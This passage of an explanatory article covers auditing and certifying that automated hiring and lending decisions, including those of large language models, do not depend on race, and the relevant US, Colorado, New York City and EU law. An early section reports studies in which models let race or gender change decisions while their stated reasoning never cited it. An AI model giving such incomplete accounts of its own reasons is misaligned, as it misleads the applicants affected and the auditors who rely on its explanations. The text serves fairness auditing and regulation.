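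An intervention on one attribute can also affect others. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examined recommendations that reflect a user's race, age or gender. In one setting, removing a race direction from Qwen3-8B lowered the rate of race-related recommendations by 13 percentage points and the rate of age-related ones by 10. Removing a gender direction from Mistral 7B lowered the rate of gender-related recommendations by 17 points but barely changed the rate of race-related ones.

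A model's internal processing may depend on race even when its decisions show no racial gap. In hiring tests, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that internal signals that influence decisions could differ between demographic groups even when the decisions did not directly show a difference. A small change to the instructions might then make race affect the outcome.

Correcting a race direction does not prove that race has no effect, either. The model may carry the same information in other directions, or in combinations that a single direction cannot capture. The tests also measure average gaps, so opposite effects can cancel out.

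### Whether the stated reasons mention race

Many models can write out their reasoning before giving an answer, but an auditor may not find race mentioned there even when it affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which changing the candidate's apparent race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. Neither appeared as a factor in the model's reasoning for any of them.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of comparison for seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model suggests features that might affect decisions, then writes two versions of each application to test them. The method reports a feature if it significantly shifts the decisions and the tested model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changes.

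In hiring, signals of race met both conditions for five models, which accepted applicants with Black-sounding names or similar signals about 3 to 5 percentage points more often. In lending, Claude Sonnet 4 approved minority applicants 6 percentage points more often in one test. The method uses McNemar's test, so it can miss effects that cancel out.

Grok 4.1 Fast discussed race much more often than the other models. For one race-related feature, it discussed race in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, it sometimes treated an applicant's background as a point in their favour. In lending, it mentioned demographic details but called them irrelevant. A mention of race in the reasoning therefore does not prove that race affected the decision.

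*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also reports only a limited relationship between bias in a model's reasoning and bias in its output. Across five models and 11 types of bias, the correlation was below 0.6 in most cases. An auditor can use the reasoning to decide what to test, but still has to change the signal of race and compare the decisions.

### What anyone can guarantee for a large model

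If a separate program deletes the name field from every application before the language model receives it, that field cannot affect the decision, just as race cannot affect a network that has no input for it. This guarantee holds for a model of any size, but it covers only that field. The applicant's name may still appear in an email address or a reference, and the model still reads their college, dialect and everything else in the application.

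For those other signals, the strongest guarantee available is statistical. An auditor can set an upper limit on how often a specified change, such as replacing one dialect with another, alters the decision across a defined distribution of applications. The limit applies only to the model, instructions and output format that the auditor tested. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that a result for one format does not certify a model for any other.

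Even compressing a model to save memory can invalidate the result. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 models compressed by storing their weights less precisely. Up to 21% of responses changed from biased to unbiased or the reverse, even when the overall bias score stayed the same.

None of these methods can prove that a signal of race in the text will never change a large language model's decision. The audits have already found many pairs of applications that suggest names sometimes change the decision.

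## What a certificate issued before deployment could cover

A certificate is a documented guarantee that a model has a given property over a given input domain. Chockler and Halpern, who proved that checking independence from race is co-NP-complete, also describe how a regulator might issue one. In their scheme, a bank submits its loan model for approval. The bank can keep the model's inner workings secret, but it has to reveal the inputs.

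### The regulator's checks

The regulator starts by listing the protected attributes, which Chockler and Halpern call sensitive variables. The bank then

1. discloses what data it collects about applicants and where it gets them, such as an application form or social media;
2. discloses which inputs the model receives and the rule for calculating them from the data;
3. lets the regulator submit inputs to the model and see the decisions; and
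4. asks for permission to use certain inputs that are correlated with protected attributes, such as salary.

An input becomes an allowed variable if the regulator approves it, which requires the bank to show a business necessity. US companies already make this argument in court to defend a neutral policy that has a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages one group more than others. A bank might show, for example, that without salaries its decisions would be so bad that it would stop lending. A harder case is a state government that prefers job applicants from prestigious universities because they have done best in the past, even though this puts African-American applicants at a disadvantage. Chockler and Halpern leave such decisions to the regulator and expect that some will lead to lawsuits.

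The regulator next looks for proxies among the other inputs. An input may not reveal much more about a protected attribute than the allowed variables already do. If X is a protected attribute, A is a set of allowed inputs and Y is a set of other inputs, the requirement is that

|P(X = x | A = a) − P(X = x | Y = y, A = a)| / sd(X) < ε,

where sd(X) is the standard deviation of X and ε is a threshold that the regulator chooses. This has to hold for every combination of values that enough applicants share to give a reliable estimate.

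The lender that looks only at postcode would fail, although it passed a paired test. Half of its applicants are white, compared with 95% of those in the North. If race is 1 for white applicants and 0 for others, its standard deviation is 0.5, so the score for postcode is (0.95 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.9.

The check includes allowed variables because two inputs that are harmless separately can reveal a protected trait together. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, equal numbers of men and women own pets, but pet ownership is correlated with a high salary only among men. If all well-paid men own pets and half of well-paid women do, a well-paid applicant without a pet must be a woman, even though pet ownership alone doesn't indicate sex.

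With 20 inputs, there are over a million sets to check, and some will exceed the threshold by chance. Chockler and Halpern think machine learning could make the search manageable, but leave this to future work. The regulator also needs to know each applicant's race, so the scheme requires the bank to ask for it. US lenders generally may not ask, so an American regulator would have to change that rule or estimate race from names and addresses. Estimating race would make the check less reliable.

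In Chockler and Halpern's 2021 preprint, the regulator also treats the direct and indirect causes of a protected attribute (its ancestors) as protected. One such cause is parents' religion, which can reveal an applicant's religion without being an effect of it. The version published in 2022 drops this rule and relies on the proxy check. The rule would not have caught every proxy. For example, if a bank learns from social media which religious holidays someone celebrates, its model contains no link between those holidays and the religion the applicant wrote on the form.

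The regulator also has to check how the bank calculates each input. Suppose a bank is allowed to use salaries and convert them into a common currency. During the conversion, it changes the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women, so a salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The model can now base its decisions entirely on sex. The proxy check would miss this because it covers only inputs that are not allowed. Comparing decisions with salary held fixed would also miss it, because the last digit would stay fixed too. A regulator who read the conversion rule carefully would notice the change.

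To find undeclared inputs, the regulator feeds the declared inputs for a sample of applicants into the model and checks whether it reproduces the bank's actual decisions.

The final check is whether protected attributes affect decisions. The regulator takes an applicant's data, changes their race and recalculates the model's inputs, but keeps the allowed inputs at their original values. The decision has to stay the same. If the bank does not use race to calculate any input, the model passes automatically, and the regulator has to rely almost entirely on the proxy check.

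### How permission to use salary can change the result

Allowing an input can make an unfair system count as fair. In an artificial example from Chockler and Halpern, a bank's model receives the size of the loan and a salary that is low for every woman and high for every man. It approves all small loans, but large loans only for people with high salaries. The table shows what happens when the regulator changes the sex of a woman who wants a large loan.

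| Is salary allowed? | Her salary | Salary after the change | Her decision | Decision after the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Low | High | Reject | Approve | Unfair |
| Yes | Low | Low | Reject | Reject | Fair |

The model treats her the same way in both rows. It counts as fair in the second only because the regulator has accepted salary as a reason for rejecting her.

Allowing an input can also make a fair system count as unfair. Suppose the bank adds a measure of impulsivity, which is low for every woman and high for every man. The new model approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so it approves everyone.

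| Is salary allowed? | Her salary and impulsivity | After changing her sex | Her decision | Decision after the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Low, low | High, high | Approve | Approve | Fair |
| Yes | Low, low | Low, high | Approve | Reject | Unfair |

The model does not qualify for a certificate, even though it approves everyone in the example, because it approves the men only when their high salaries make up for their impulsivity scores. Nobody in the example has both a low salary and high impulsivity. If men with low salaries applied, the model would reject them while still approving women with the same salaries.

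Allowing another variable can therefore make the test harder to pass, and disallowing one can make it easier, so a regulator needs to repeat the check after any change to the list of allowed variables. Adding a protected attribute also requires a new check, but removing one cannot make a fair system unfair.

### Is it enough to check real applicants?

Chockler and Halpern recommend running the final check on real applicants instead of all possible ones. The check runs the model once per applicant for each combination of protected values. With a million applicants and six racial categories, a model that handles a million inputs per second would finish in six seconds.

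They argue that only the inputs of real applicants matter. After approving the model, the regulator would get data on all new applicants and repeat the checks on a sample. Anyone who suspected discrimination could complain, and the regulator could quickly check that person's case. Fines would discourage banks from hiding data.

This is a workable way to supervise a bank, but the regulator could not certify that race would never be a cause of a decision. If it checked 100,000 randomly chosen applicants and found no effect, it could be 95% confident only that race decides the outcome for no more than about 30 applicants in every million. Even that limit holds only if future applicants resemble past ones. Race affects the first example lender's decisions only for people with good records and low incomes, so the lender would pass if every applicant so far had a high income. If it then opened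 a branch in a poorer area, race would start to decide cases, and the regulator might not find out until the lender had turned people down.

Past applicants may also be unrepresentative because people who expect a rejection don't apply. And the regulator's initial data would come from the bank, which could leave out the most revealing cases. Chockler and Halpern expect later checks and complaints to expose this. But a rejected applicant sees only their own result and may have no reason to suspect that race affected it.

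The bank may also be better than the regulator at finding proxies. Its model could use a combination of inputs that reveals race but that the regulator's software misses. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge the problem and say it needs further research. Access to the model's weights might help the regulator, but their scheme is designed to let the bank keep them private.

For small models, a verifier such as FairQuant can sometimes cover every possible input, so the regulator may not have to rely on a sample. A bank that wants a certificate that race is never a cause of its model's decisions could choose a model that a verifier can cover in full, or one that has no race input.

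### What a certificate should state

A certificate is useful only if someone else can tell exactly what it covers. The table gives an example for the lender that awards one point for each $1,000 of income and half a point for being white, and approves anyone with at least 50 points.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 1.0, with a cut-off of 50 points |
| Inputs and how the lender calculates them | Income from the application form, rounded down to whole thousands of dollars; race as "white" or "not white" |
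| Input domain | All incomes from $0 to $1 million, with either entry for race |
| Property | Changing only the entry for race never changes the decision to approve or reject |
| Allowed variables and proxies | Not assessed, so income may act as a proxy for race |
| Method | The auditor ran the model on all 2,002 possible inputs |
| Remaining uncertainty | None within the domain, if the lender uses the version that the auditor tested |
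| Events that void the certificate | A new cut-off, more precise incomes, new inputs, retraining, or an applicant who earns over $1 million |

If the auditor tested only a sample, the certificate would also need to include the sample's source and an upper limit on how often race could affect a decision. For a language model, it would need to include the instructions, the output format and the exact changes the auditor made to the text.

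Every statement in this certificate is true, although the lender gives white applicants extra points. With incomes in whole thousands, the bonus never changes a decision. But if the lender also used the points to set interest rates, white applicants could pay less than others with the same income. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers "any aspect of a credit transaction", as the CFPB notes in its 2026 rule. A certificate for approvals alone would leave out much of what the law covers, so the certified property has to specify every output that matters to applicants.

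### The people and software around the model

A certified model can be part of a system in which race still matters. Fraud-detection software might wrongly remove more applicants of one race before the model sees them. A loan officer might review everyone just below the cut-off and be more lenient towards applicants of one race. Chockler and Halpern's scheme covers the software that turns applicants' data into inputs, but not what people do with the model's output.

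Human review often guards against bad automated decisions, but it also adds a decision that the certificate doesn't cover and an auditor can't rerun. The lender could hide names and addresses from the officer, or an auditor could compare how officers treat matched test files, but neither would prove that race never affects the officer's decisions.

Software around the model can sometimes provide the guarantee. Suppose a model has an input for race and always gives the same answer to the same application. The lender could run every application once for each race and approve it if the model approves any version. The entry for race could then never affect the final decision, however the model uses it. The first example lender would approve everyone with a good record. Deleting the race input would give the same guarantee more simply, but might make the model less accurate or require retraining.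 Neither method would stop proxies for race from affecting the decision.

After deployment, the regulator has to make sure that the bank still uses the certified model. It can repeat the check for undeclared inputs by running the certified version on recent applications and comparing the results with the bank's decisions. If a secret update had changed 1% of decisions, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the changed decisions. The check works only if the bank keeps the inputs, the decision and the model version for every application.

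A certificate can also go out of date even if the model stays the same. Whether an input is a proxy depends on who applies, as Chockler and Halpern point out. If a neighbourhood becomes more segregated, its postcode predicts race better than it did when the regulator approved the model. The regulator therefore has to repeat the proxy check regularly.

### What US discrimination law requires

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from making certain decisions "because of" race or sex. In *Bostock*, which *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* quotes, the Supreme Court read this phrase as incorporating the but-for test. An applicant can therefore rely on evidence that a different race would have changed the outcome, and race need not be the only but-for cause. Since the Civil Rights Act of 1991, an employer can also be liable without but-for causation if race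 was a motivating factor in the decision, even if other factors motivated it too.

A certificate of independence from race would be strong evidence against a claim that the model responded to the race entry. But it covers only the standard comparison in discrimination testing, which *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) describes as a comparison with someone who differs only in the protected attribute. The paper proposes instead comparing the applicant with the person they would have been without that attribute's effects on everything else about them, which could give a different result. The certificate also would not rule out a claim that the employer used proxies, a practice that Chockler and Halpern, citing earlier legal research, describe as incompatible with US discrimination law.

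Title VII also allows claims of disparate impact, as the Supreme Court held in *Griggs* in 1971. An employer can therefore break the law with a model that ignores race if the model disproportionately excludes one group and the employer can't justify it. The Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims too.

The law on credit is less settled. The CFPB's 2026 rule says the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims, because the Act's text does not refer to the effects of a lender's policies. The earlier rule relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, which said courts and agencies could consider those effects. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. The new rule took effect on 21 July, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may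 not agree with the agency's interpretation. In October, the National Urban League filed the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

A 2025 executive order also made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact claims as far as possible. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped pursuing them, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. These decisions affect what agencies do but do not repeal Title VII, so job applicants can still sue.

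The CFPB's interpretation makes independence from race more valuable to a lender. But neither the Equal Credit Opportunity Act nor Title VII requires anyone to prove that a model is independent of race before using it.

### Colorado, New York City and Europe

Colorado came closer to requiring prevention with a 2024 AI law that would have made companies take steps against algorithmic discrimination. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and in May the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires companies to give people information. The old law never took effect, and the new one starts on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan 2026, *A view from DC*).

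The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, including hiring and lending. A company must tell people that it uses such a tool. If someone gets an unfavourable decision, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's role and how to request more information, such as the tool's version number and the types of personal data it used. The person can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and must not simply defer to the tool.

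Several of the law's other requirements would make a certificate easier to maintain. Developers have to describe a tool's intended uses and known limitations, and tell the companies that use it about updates likely to materially affect its output. Developers and these companies have to keep records, which can include version numbers and change logs, for at least three years. But the law does not require a test for bias, let alone proof that a tool's output is independent of race. Companies remain liable under existing discrimination laws, and complying with the new law is not a defence.

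The details were still unsettled in late October, when Colorado held a hearing on its draft rules. According to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The Chamber objected that this promise would not bind the office in future cases.

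New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have a recent bias audit by an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor calculates each racial group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate. The law sets no minimum for this ratio. A tool could also get a perfect ratio of 1 even if race decided every case. The lender that approves applicants who are white or have high incomes, but not both, would get this ratio if half of each group had high incomes, although changing any applicant's race would reverse the decision.

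The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies most systems for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It requires their developers to examine training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. Of these duties, the assessment is closest to a certificate issued before deployment. It covers data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, but the Act does not require proof that changing someone's race could never change a decision.

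Such a certificate would also give only limited protection under European discrimination law. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, explain that in the UK, removing a protected attribute from a model does not prevent liability for direct discrimination. The model can still discriminate directly through an exact proxy, a feature that corresponds exactly to the protected attribute. UK courts have treated pregnancy as an exact proxy for being female, and a state retirement age that differed for men and women as an exact proxy for sex. EU law takes the same approach. In the UK, the claimant does not have to prove intent to discriminate.

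The postcode lender's proxy is not exact, because 5% of northern applicants are not white. In the UK, its policy would be more likely to count as indirect discrimination, which a company can defend by justifying the policy. If everyone in the North were white and nobody in the South were, the lender could be liable for direct discrimination, even with a valid certificate that its model never uses the race entry.
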